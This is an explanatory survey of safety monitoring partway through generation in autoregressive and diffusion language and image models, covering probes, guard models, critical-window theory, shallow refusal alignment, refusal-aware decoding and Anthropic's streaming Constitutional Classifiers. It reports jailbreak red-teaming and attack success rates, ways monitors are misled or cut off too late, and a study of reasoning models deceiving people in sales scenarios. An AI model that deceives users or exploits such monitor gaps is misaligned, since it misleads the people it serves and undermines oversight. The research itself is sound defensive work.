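# Intervening partway through generation in diffusion and autoregressive models

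## How the two kinds of model generate, and what exists partway through

Generative AI models build text or images in stages. An autoregressive model, the usual kind for text, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A diffusion model starts from noise or blanks and refines the whole output over many rounds. Between stages, the computer's memory always contains an unfinished result, and whoever runs the model can inspect it, change it or stop generation. Simpler safety filters act only on the request before generation starts and on the finished output. What a filter can do partway through depends on what exists at that point, which differs a good deal between the two kinds of model.

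### Autoregressive text

A language model assigns a probability to any text. An autoregressive model does it by multiplying together one probability per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the whole text, xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given". The formula is exact because every distribution over texts factors this way. To generate text, the network computes one factor at a time, using the tokens so far to produce a probability for each possible next token. Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the network again. Dieleman (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, points out in *Continuous diffusion language models* that every step is the same task, so the model can reuse the same parameters at every position, and that training can still cover all positions in parallel.

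Suppose an autoregressive model is 60 tokens into a 128-token answer. The first 60 tokens are finished and in reading order, so a person or another program can read them as they stand. They will not change unless outside software deletes them. The model has also computed hidden states, which are its internal activations for each token at each layer, and a probability distribution for token 61. There is no text yet for later positions, such as token 90. The hidden states may well carry some information about where the answer is heading, but a monitor that reads only text has to judge from the part already written.

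### Images

Diffusion models learn to reverse a process of gradual corruption. In the standard version, as Dieleman describes it, the corruption adds Gaussian noise little by little until the noise overpowers the signal. For an image x₀, treated as a long list of numbers, the noisy version at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise and aₜ is the cumulative signal fraction, close to 1 for a nearly clean image and close to 0 for nearly pure noise. During training, software mixes a real image with noise at a random level, and the network learns to predict ε from the mixture, usually with a caption as a further input. Generation runs the other way, from pure noise towards aₜ = 1.

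If the network can predict the noise, it has also implicitly predicted the picture. Rearranging the formula gives the clean estimate, the finished image that the model expects from its current noisy state:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · predicted noise) / √aₜ

A common form of the reverse step then uses this estimate directly:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · predicted noise

At each step, the sampler estimates the finished image, then mixes back in slightly less noise than there was before. Other samplers also add a little fresh noise each time. Every denoising step therefore produces an estimate of the finished image without an extra run of the network.

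The clean estimate is less accurate early in generation. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts roughly the average of all the images that could have produced the current noisy state. Early on, many images fit, so their average is a blur with perhaps some layout and colour. Early estimates are also more sensitive to errors in the predicted noise, because the formula multiplies those errors by √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ), which is about 10 when aₜ is 0.01, 1 when aₜ is 0.5, and a third when aₜ is 0.9.

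Most image generators do all this on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, instead of on pixels. In the original Stable Diffusion, a 512-by-512 colour image, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers. A separate network, the decoder, turns the final latent into pixels. A monitor can decode the clean estimate and pass it to an ordinary image classifier, which requires running the decoder for each check. Or it can read the latent or the hidden states directly, which takes less compute but needs a classifier trained for the purpose.

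Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction of travel along a straight path between noise and image. A similar rearrangement gives an estimate of the clean image at any step.

### Text by diffusion

Gaussian noise can't be applied directly to text, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Dieleman describes two solutions. In 2021, researchers replaced the noise with a discrete form of corruption that acts on the tokens themselves. In 2022, others represented tokens as vectors and added Gaussian noise to those. Nearly all new work after 2023 used the discrete approach, though Dieleman sees the continuous one becoming popular again in 2026.

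The most common discrete method is masked diffusion, where corruption means replacing tokens with blanks. At generation time, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, explain, the prompt stays in place as a fixed prefix and every position of the answer starts blank. The model then predicts a token for all positions at once, and the software keeps only some of the predictions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, write the update like this, with Cₜ standing for the blank positions chosen at step t:

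- if position i is in Cₜ, it takes the predicted token;
- otherwise it stays as it was.

A token kept in this way is called a committed token, and ordinary masked decoding does not change it again. Decoders usually choose which positions to commit by confidence. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes how LLaDA, an early open model of this type, predicts the entire answer at each step and then turns the least confident predictions back into blanks, fewer each time, until none remain.

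Take the answer "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level". Halfway through, the state might be

Water ▢ at ▢ degrees ▢ sea ▢

which a reader can half guess and a text classifier may find hard to judge. But the model also has a ranked list of candidates for each blank. Filling every blank with its top candidate produces a complete draft, the textual counterpart of an image model's clean estimate.

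Remasking means turning a token back into a blank. LLaDA's normal routine remasks only new predictions that the software never committed. Some other methods remask tokens that were already committed, which reverses an earlier decision and makes the model write them again.

Diffusion language models generate faster when they commit several tokens per step, but the software picks each of those tokens independently, so they may not fit together. If two neighbouring blanks could hold "ice cream" or "apple pie", independent choices can yield "ice pie". Decoders reduce such errors by committing only tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold.

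#### Blocks

Current diffusion language models rarely denoise a long answer all at once. They divide it into short blocks and complete these one at a time from left to right, generating the tokens within each block in any order. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lists five large families of masked models, all of which use 32-token blocks.

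In this scheme, an autoregressive model is the case where a block holds one token. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, used this by starting with a finished autoregressive model and training it with blocks of 1, then 4, 32 and 64 tokens, and eventually 4,096, at which point the whole sequence was one block. After a long stretch of training at that size, the blocks were shrunk again to a small size such as 32. Short blocks give a monitor part of what autoregressive text offers, because everything before the current block is complete and in order.

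#### Models that can change their minds

In some newer systems, the model can change a token after committing it. LLaDA2.1, for example, applies two probability thresholds at each step (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *LLaDA2.1*). The model fills a blank with its top candidate if that candidate's probability exceeds the first threshold. It replaces a token already in place if a different candidate's probability exceeds the second. An optional setting also lets it edit blocks it has already finished. This is meant to speed up generation, since the model can fill blanks with less probable candidates if it can correct mistakes later.

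These edits replace one token with another in the same place. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) adds deletion and insertion, where an insertion puts a new blank in front of an existing token and shifts everything after the blank. The business news outlet Yicai reported in *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026) that Ant released LLaDA2.2 with this kind of editing in July 2026. A monitor that tracks the token at position 40 from step to step would have to account for tokens moving to new positions.

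*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from Google DeepMind that starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens instead of a blank one. At each step, the model predicts every position anew, and the software keeps the tokens with low uncertainty and randomises the rest. Any token can change at any step. Once a canvas is finished, it becomes part of the prompt, and the model starts a new one.

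The best-known commercial diffusion language models are Inception's Mercury series. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Inception's chief executive, Ermon, calls the method "parallel refinement", in which the model produces several tokens at the same time. Liu and colleagues give Mercury 2's speed as 1,009 tokens per second, against 89 for the autoregressive Claude Haiku 4.5. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports 1,068 tokens per second for Mercury 3, released in October 2026, but gives no details of the decoding. At that speed, a 128-token answer takes about an eighth of a second, which leaves little time for a slow monitor to intervene partway through.

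### One answer and one image, counted

Software can intervene after every run of the network except the last, because each of those runs leaves an unfinished state. An answer of 128 tokens, the length that Wang and colleagues use in some of their experiments, offers 127 chances to intervene if the model generates one token per run. An image made in 50 denoising steps offers 49.

The number of runs LLaDA needs depends on how many tokens it commits per run. Bie and colleagues report averages of 3.08 tokens per run for the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 and 5.93 for the same-sized LLaDA2.1 in its fast mode. DiffusionGemma can take up to 48 steps per canvas, but Engels and colleagues find that it usually stops after 12 to 16.

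| Process | Runs of the network | Unfinished states | What is readable at each | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive text | 128 | 127 | A finished prefix, its hidden states, odds for the next token | Only what comes next |
| Masked diffusion, one token per step | 128 | 127 | Scattered committed tokens, a guess for every blank, hidden states for all positions | The blanks |
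| LLaDA2.0, blocks of 32 | About 42 | About 41 | Finished blocks, then one partly filled | Blanks in the current block |
| LLaDA2.1, fast mode | About 22 | About 21 | The same | The current block, and earlier ones if the setting allows |
| DiffusionGemma | Usually 12–16, at most 48 | Usually 11–15, at most 47 | A full canvas of tokens, some still random | Every token on the canvas |
| Image diffusion | 50 | 49 | A noisy latent, a clean estimate that needs decoding, hidden states | The whole image |

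The LLaDA rows are averages over many benchmarks, and the results vary widely between them. In fast mode, LLaDA2.1 commits 13.81 tokens per run on a set of short programming problems and 2.24 on a test of instruction following. At those rates, a 128-token program would take about nine runs and a 128-token reply to detailed instructions about 57, so a monitor has fewer chances to intervene when the text is predictable.

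Fewer moments partway through generation don't necessarily provide less information. At a given layer, an autoregressive model computes one hidden state per token, or 128 for a 128-token answer. A masked model that re-encodes all 128 positions at each of 128 steps computes 16,384. Many of these will be nearly identical, so the gain in information must be much smaller than the 128-fold difference in number. But they still record how each position developed, and autoregressive generation has no equivalent record.

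### Watching, stopping, steering and revising

Watching means judging the unfinished output without changing it. The monitor may read text, a decoded clean estimate, a latent, hidden states or the model's probabilities. By itself this changes nothing for the user, but it can, for instance, queue a conversation for human review.

Early stopping ends generation when a monitor raises an alarm. This has few drawbacks for images, because the user has seen nothing yet and stopping at step 10 of 50 saves four fifths of the computation. Chat services, however, commonly display text as the model generates it, so the user may already have seen the harmful part by the time of the alarm. A service using a diffusion language model could withhold each block until it is complete, which is a short wait for a block of 32 tokens.

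Steering, or guidance, changes the next step to make some outcomes more likely. In an autoregressive model, it can raise or lower the odds of particular next tokens. In an image model, it can adjust the predicted noise, for example with the help of a classifier. In masked diffusion, it can also influence which predictions the model commits. A developer can steer every generation from the first step, without waiting for an alarm.

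Revising undoes part of what the model has already generated. For autoregressive text, this means deleting back to an earlier point and generating again from there, which discards everything after that point, including any good text. Masked diffusion allows more local changes, because the software can remask a few suspect tokens in the middle and keep the text on both sides. With images, one can add noise back to all or part of the picture and denoise again. In a model like DiffusionGemma, steering and revising are harder to distinguish, since any attempt to steer the next step may also rewrite existing tokens.

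### Measuring a monitor

Two types of monitor are common in this field. A probe is a small classifier that reads the generating model's hidden states. The simplest, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the output as unsafe if the total, w · h + b, is above zero. A guard model is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The monitor that Liu and colleagues built from probes has fewer than 0.93 million parameters, about 0.01% of the 8 billion in Llama Guard 3, the guard model that Wang and colleagues use. But a guard model works with any generator because it needs only the text, while a probe needs access to the model's internals and must be trained on that particular model.

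The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless generations that a monitor flags. Recall is the share of unsafe ones that it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 combines the latter two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is popular because it is a single number, but it depends heavily on how common unsafe content is in the test set. For example, a monitor with 80 percent recall and a 2 percent false-alarm rate, tested on 1,000 generations of which half are unsafe, catches 400 and raises 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.88. If only 5 of the 1,000 are unsafe, the same monitor catches 4 and raises about 20 false alarms, and its F1 drops to 0.28. Ordinary traffic is presumably closer to the second case, so an F1 score from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to how many false alarms users would meet.

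A monitor that checks an answer repeatedly during generation has many chances to be wrong about it. If each of 127 checks had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, 12 percent of harmless answers would trigger at least one. The true figure would be lower because successive checks cover nearly the same text and their errors are correlated, but the false-alarm rate per finished answer would still differ from the rate per check. Detection delay is the number of tokens or steps between the start of the unsafe content and the alarm. A monitor with an excellent F1 score can still have too long a delay to be useful for streamed text.

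Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that end in an unsafe answer, so it measures the whole system rather than the monitor. Wang and colleagues measure it with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. On StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, the rate is 86.26 percent for LLaDA without instruction tuning and 1.29 percent for the tuned version. Any such figure depends on the judge's accuracy and on which text the judge is shown. If a system stops halfway and substitutes a refusal, a judge shown only the final message will count the answer as safe, even if the user saw sixty harmful tokens first.

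## How early the outcome is settled

After the first few tokens or denoising steps, a monitor has little information about the final output, which could still turn out in many different ways. A later judgment can be more accurate, but by then a small correction may no longer change the outcome. The best time to intervene therefore depends on when and how suddenly the outcome is settled.

Researchers noticed that features of the pictures made by image generators, such as the type of object shown, often emerge within a few consecutive denoising steps, which they called a critical window. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) gives a theory of these windows that also covers language models.

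### The theory of critical windows

The theory extends the idea behind diffusion, reversing gradual damage, to other generators. The damage to a finished output X must come in stages, each of which depends only on the one before and holds less information about X. Adding noise and blanking out tokens both meet these conditions. So does deleting a text's tokens one at a time from the end. Undoing one deletion means predicting the next token, as an autoregressive model does. The mathematics is the same in all three cases because it uses only the step-by-step structure.

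Li, Karan and Chen also assume that the model's outputs are a mixture of groups, such as safe and unsafe answers, each with its own distribution and weight. These distributions can have any shape, whereas earlier theories required a specific one, such as Gaussian clusters. The damage has to work the same way on every group. X is whatever the model generates, so the theory does not cover how well the model imitates real data.

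Suppose a model draws cats, dogs and cars, and we add noise to one of its cat pictures and have the model denoise it again. The result is still a cat if we add a little noise, and could be any of the three if the noise is overwhelming. In between, there may be a range where the noise hides the difference between cats and dogs but not the difference between pets and cars. In that range, the model draws cats and dogs in their usual ratio.

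The main theorem states this in terms of total variation distance, TV, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It has a practical meaning for monitoring. If two groups are equally common, the best possible classifier assigns a sample to the right one with probability (1 + TV)/2, and no monitor that reads only the current state can do better. Write p(G, t) for the distribution of group G after an amount of damage t, and choose a small number ε. Then:

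- T_start is the largest t at which TV(p(pets, t), p(cars, t)) ≥ 1 − ε², so pets and cars are still almost perfectly distinguishable;
- T_end is the smallest t at which TV(p(cats, t), p(pets, t)) ≤ ε, so cats are almost indistinguishable from pets in general.

Damage cat pictures by any amount T between T_end and T_start, regenerate them, and call the resulting distribution q. The theorem is that

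TV(q, p(pets, 0)) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the total weight of cars divided by that of pets. The proof is short. Processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so once noise has hidden the difference between cats and dogs, denoising can't restore it. Bayes' rule then limits how often a damaged pet comes back as a car. The critical window for cats lies between the noise level at which regeneration gives any pet and the lower level at which it gives only cats. One generation can pass through several windows, each narrowing the possibilities further.

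The theorem doesn't guarantee that a window is narrow. T_end can exceed T_start, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The bound is also looser for rare outcomes. If one answer in 200 is unsafe and we want to know whether an unsafe answer stays unsafe when regenerated, W is 199 and the multiplier on ε is about 142, so the two groups must be very well separated for the bound to be useful.

### A case small enough to work out

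Suppose the data consist of a single number, which is +3 or −3 with equal probability. At signal fraction a, the model sees √a times that number plus √(1 − a) times random noise. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds in favour of +3 are 6√a · xₜ/(1 − a), where xₜ is the noisy value. If the true number is +3, xₜ averages 3√a, so the expected log-odds for the true side are

2 · a · 9/(1 − a)

Log-odds of L correspond to a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−L).

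| Signal fraction a | Expected log-odds | Confidence at that value | How often the likelier side is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 7.7 | Above 0.999 | 97.5% |

Most of the change happens while the state is still mainly noise. At a = 0.3, the last column is lower than expected from the confidence because the log-odds vary from run to run, and about one run in 40 still ends on the side that looked less likely.

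Li, Karan and Chen solve the many-dimensional version, with two Gaussian clusters centred on μ and −μ. In the usual notation, the window lies around a = 1/‖μ‖², which is 1/9 for the example above, and its width doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A feature that shifts 100 numbers by 3 each has ‖μ‖ = 30, so the model settles it around a = 1/900, when the state is almost pure noise. This is one reason layout appears before fine detail and some properties of an image can be predicted from its early states. For real image models, whose data have no simple formula, *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a way to locate the windows from the trained model.

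In text, each token adds evidence. For two kinds of answer, A and B, the log-odds after k tokens are

log(P(A)/P(B)) + the sum over i = 1 to k of log[p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, A)/p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, B)]

Ten tokens that are each twice as likely in a refusal as in a compliant answer multiply the odds of a refusal by 1,024, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.999. A single word that is a thousand times as likely in a refusal has about the same effect at once, and "sorry" at the start of an answer is presumably close to that. Evidence can also build up slowly. Li, Karan and Chen model problem-solving as a random walk in which a strong solver steps the right way with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window's length is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ makes it four times as long.

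Masked diffusion can settle the outcome very abruptly. If a model can write only two texts, which differ in 50 positions, then revealing any one of those positions identifies the text. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a window from 99.8 percent of tokens masked to 91 percent. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares types of diffusion on texts drawn from a large random set. For texts of d tokens, the window's share of the noise range is of order log(d)/d in masked diffusion and √(log(d)/d) in Gaussian diffusion or in diffusion that corrupts text with random tokens. At 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants, that is 0.7 percent against 8 percent. Real text may well behave differently, because random strings have no grammar or topic.

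### Resampling real language models

To look for critical windows in an autoregressive model, one can cut an answer off at various points, have the model finish it many times from each point, and count how often the outcome stays the same. Li, Karan and Chen first did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sentences, each with a blank to fill with one of two words. As the theory predicts, the probability of getting the same choices jumped exactly where the tokens first revealed each choice.

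They then tested three models on seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, with 400 questions per benchmark and 100 regenerations per cut. They counted a critical window wherever the probability of the same final answer jumped by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. On the MATH benchmark, windows occurred in 42.2 percent of Llama's answers, 30.2 percent of Phi-3's and 16.6 percent of Qwen-2.5's. Most answers had no sharp window, either because the probability rose gradually or because it was high from the start. Answers with a window were less accurate for every model and benchmark, by as much as 73 percentage points. A question on which the model is unsure would tend to produce both a window and a mistake, so this doesn't show that windows cause mistakes.

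The theory has been less useful for building a monitor. Li, Karan and Chen built an attack detector that compares how probable a text is under a normal model and under one without safety training. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it caught at most 10 percent of any type of attack, while a small neural network applied to hidden states caught 66 to 100 percent.

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used resampling to study deception in four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. They tested the models in five situations where misleading someone is advantageous, such as selling a used car with hidden defects. They generated 50 continuations after each selected sentence of the reasoning and measured the share that ended deceptively. The proportion of deceptive runs containing a single sentence that raised this share by more than 30 percentage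 points ranged from 16.0 percent for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These sentences appeared, on average, 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning, so a monitor that checked only the opening would have missed the shifts.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Refusal, by contrast, tends to come at the very start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers in 68.6 percent of cases. When the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For the Gemma base model, the same words cut the rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

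A base model already continues a refusal sensibly once it has begun one, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening. Qi and colleagues found evidence of this by comparing the next-token probabilities of safety-trained and base models along harmful answers. The two differed mostly in the first few tokens. They called this shallow alignment and traced it to the training data. People rarely write examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and if a model always refuses at once, training seldom penalises what it would have written after a harmful start.

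Other training can affect later parts of the answer. Qi and colleagues obtained more robust models by training on answers that start badly and then recover. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that, at positions 20 to 100, suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmful content in a model's hidden states grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs appear mainly when software inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and reads the hidden states there. Even a shallowly aligned model's hidden states may therefore provide a usable warning well after the point at which the model could have refused.

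### Early steps and early positions in diffusion models

A diffusion language model can commit a word near the end of the answer in its first step, so Wang and colleagues could test separately whether the timing of a refusal matters and whether its position does. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of both LLaDA and Dream, two open masked models.

In the tuned models, the words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top candidate within the first 8 percent of denoising steps and the first 2 to 8 percent of positions. To vary the position while keeping the timing fixed, Wang and colleagues placed a short refusal in the blank answer before denoising began. The attack success rates on StrongREJECT were:

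| Position of the refusal | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| None placed | 86.26% | 66.45% |
| Start of the answer | 7.67% | 10.86% |
| One eighth of the way along | 16.61% | 24.60% |
| One quarter | 35.14% | 35.78% |
| Halfway | 35.46% | 48.56% |
| Three quarters | 41.85% | 60.38% |

Inserting a refusal early in the answer still halves LLaDA's rate when generation is three quarters complete, but it has little effect on Dream's. Some of the effect may come from the judge, since all these answers now contain a refusal, whatever else is in them. Early compliant text raises the rate in both diffusion and autoregressive models.

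Wang and colleagues then varied the timing. At one chosen step, from 1 to 64, the software checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the top candidate at any blank position and, if so, committed it there. For the base models, this lowered the attack success rate at the earliest steps and did little after about step 8. The researchers call this pattern shallow-step alignment, but it may instead arise because refusal words are the top candidate less often at later steps, and the software changed nothing when none was. Many leading positions are also likely to be filled by then, so a late refusal word would have to go somewhere less influential.

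Tuned models can give unsafe answers even when refusal words come up early, because the decoder may not commit those words. In 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the top candidate for one of the first 16 positions, but the decoder committed one in only 4.1 percent. In safe answers, the figures were 100 and 98 percent. A monitor that only looked for refusal words among the top candidates would therefore barely have distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones. Refusal words stayed probable for an average of 7.4 consecutive steps in unsafe answers and 21.3 in safe ones, so duration was more informative. Dream showed the same pattern.

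#### A decoding rule that keeps early refusals

Wang and colleagues turned this into a rule called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, or RAEC. It acts only in the first 8 denoising steps and on the first 8 positions of the answer. For each blank there, it adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal words, and separately those of a list of compliance words such as "sure". It commits the likeliest refusal word if, for three steps in a row:

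- the refusal total exceeds a threshold, 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream;
- the refusal total exceeds the compliance total by at least 0.001;
- a refusal word is among the ten likeliest candidates.

The rule can do this at most twice per answer. It needs no training and no extra runs of the network, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. The thresholds are tiny and mark the level that the probabilities of refusal words stayed below in 95 percent of measurements on harmless programming requests.

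The gains are moderate. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 28.75 to 23.25 percent for LLaDA and from 10.00 to 5.25 percent for Dream. Under an attack designed for diffusion models, it fell from 40.50 to 34.00 percent for LLaDA and from 26.50 to 12.75 percent for Dream. An adaptive attack on LLaDA still succeeded 36 percent of the time, down from 48 percent. On plain StrongREJECT, LLaDA got slightly worse, from 1.28 to 1.60 percent, a difference of one answer. Two human evaluators read LLaDA's answers under attack on a smaller benchmark and judged 7 and 8 percent of them unsafe with the rule, compared with 14 and 12 percent without it.

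Accuracy on school mathematics and on sorting news articles fell by half a percentage point or less. Neither test is designed to detect refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the most likely harm from a rule like this. The experiments also cover only older masked models. Models that write in short blocks always fill the leading positions first, so early steps and early positions partly coincide again. A model that can edit committed tokens could overwrite the early refusal.

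### Predicting the outcome and changing it

An intervention may still change the outcome after a monitor can predict it. Experiments often measure either how early a monitor can predict the outcome or how late an intervention can change it, but not both.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from there, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They then used a linear probe to predict the label from the hidden state at the end of the last sentence. With 500 tokens of complete reasoning, the probe reached an F1 of 69.1 on StrongREJECT, against 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text and 27.0 for random guessing. Reasoning that looked harmful often led to a refusal, and reasoning that looked safe often led to an unsafe answer, which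 misled every monitor that relied on the text.

The probe also worked before the reasoning was complete. Its F1 for predicting the eventual answer rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it, and Chan and colleagues judge that the probe needs about half of the reasoning to predict reliably. A probe trained to predict 50 sentences ahead scored 35 to 40 when given five sentences or fewer, and 50 to 60 when given 30 to 40. The F1 scores are for identifying safe answers, because up to three quarters of the answers were unsafe, so they don't directly show how many unsafe answers an alarm would catch. The models had received no safety training after learning to reason. Chan and colleagues caution that the hidden states may correlate with the answers without causing them.

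In diffusion language models, too, the answer can appear before it is final. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined school mathematics problems that LLaDA eventually got right. By halfway through denoising, the correct answer had appeared as the top candidate in 97.2 percent of cases when the software chose at random which predictions to blank out again, but in only 24.2 percent when it blanked out the least confident ones. The second test also used 32-token blocks, and the final answer usually sits in a late block, so the order of writing may explain much of the difference. Whatever the cause, a monitor tuned to one decoding schedule could detect the answer much later under another.

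An answer that a model can give early in its reasoning can still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) asked models for an immediate answer at many points in their reasoning about arithmetic, and counted the answer as settled only once it was correct and stayed correct. Models could often answer correctly before any reasoning, but in every condition tested, at most 18.8 percent of runs were settled halfway through.

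In other cases, the outcome is predictable but hard to correct. A readout in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) predicted how firmly an agent leaned towards one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But an explicit instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning moved the agent to the intended action in only 1.0 percent of cases, and attempts to shift its hidden states also failed. Those attempts covered only certain layers and directions, so others might work. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that once GPT-OSS-20B had formed its answer, altering the numbers in the rest of its reasoning had little or no effect on that answer, even though the model often went on to question or recheck it.

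The resampling tests described earlier measure what a model would do if left alone, which can make an outcome look more fixed than it is. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about images and text. When the models were under attack, drawing up to 20 alternatives for the next reasoning step produced none that passed the safety scorer, so by a resampling test the outcome was nearly settled. The researchers then inserted "Wait, think safely" whenever a step scored as unsafe. This cut the attack success rate from 63.33 to 5.74 percent for one model and from 69.07 to 5.65 percent for another. Inserting the phrase only in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

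Ghosal and colleagues always allowed the phrase from the first step and varied only when to stop, so they did not measure how late it could start and still work. Wang and colleagues varied the starting point, but they used a single refusal word and did not remove anything the model had already written. An intervention that turns committed tokens back into blanks might still work after step 8.

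## Training a monitor to judge unfinished text

A monitor that can stop an answer midway has to classify the text after every token, but its training examples usually have one label for the whole response. If a 300-token answer is labelled unsafe, it's unclear whether the monitor should have flagged it at token 12 or at token 200. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". Nothing in it is unsafe so far, and it could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

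Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, took a classifier trained on complete responses and reran it on every prefix. The classifier, built on the open language model Qwen2.5-7B, correctly passed 93.3 percent of benign responses when it read them whole but only 63.2 percent when it judged them as they grew, so it would have interrupted more than a third of harmless answers. Repeated checks probably explain some of the drop, and half-finished text is also unlike the classifier's training data.

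Training on prefixes, with the full response's label copied to each one, causes a different problem. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log p for an unsafe example and −log(1 − p) for a safe one, where p is the predicted probability of "unsafe". For a prefix that occurs in many examples, the average loss is lowest when p equals the share of those examples labeled unsafe. If half of them are, the monitor learns to output 0.5 even when the prefix itself is harmless. That forecast is correct for the training set but too high for ordinary traffic, where unsafe endings are far rarer. Even an accurate forecast is a questionable reason to cut off text that is still harmless.

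The monitor may also learn to ignore the response. In the first set of training data for HaloGuard 2.0, an open monitor from the company Astroware AI, 97.8 percent of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. A monitor can get a low loss on such data by judging only the request. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. The monitor judged only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly.

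### A score at every token

The best-documented attempt to solve these problems is a series of systems from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the first, which protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the system's training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the output while the model is still writing.

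The output classifier is a language model with an added value head, a linear layer that turns the hidden state at each token into a score z. The score is the log-odds of harm, so the corresponding probability is σ(z). If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the output. The classifier stores its earlier computations, so it can process each new token in one step without rereading the whole text.

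For a response of T tokens with label y, the training loss is

L = λ · (next-token prediction loss) + the sum over t = 1 to T of BCE(y, pₜ)

where BCE is binary cross-entropy and pₜ is the predicted probability that the full response is harmful, given the first t tokens. The next-token term keeps the classifier practised at ordinary language modelling, and λ sets how much that matters.

The simplest choice for pₜ is σ(zₜ), the current probability. Sharma and colleagues got better results with the cumulative maximum, the highest probability so far. A stop is final, so low scores on later tokens can't undo a score high enough to trigger one. Suppose the probabilities on a harmless four-token response are 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the current probability, the loss is 1.64. With the cumulative maximum, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the loss rises to 3.72 because the spike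 at the second token counts three times.

The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore blended the two:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₜ) + ω · (highest σ(z) up to t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily, reaching 1 three quarters of the way through training. As a result, the loss penalises false spikes heavily, but it still penalises low scores on the harmless opening of a response that later becomes harmful.

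Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype, which refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had gotten answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report briefly looked like a success because of a bug, unrelated to the classifier's accuracy, that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

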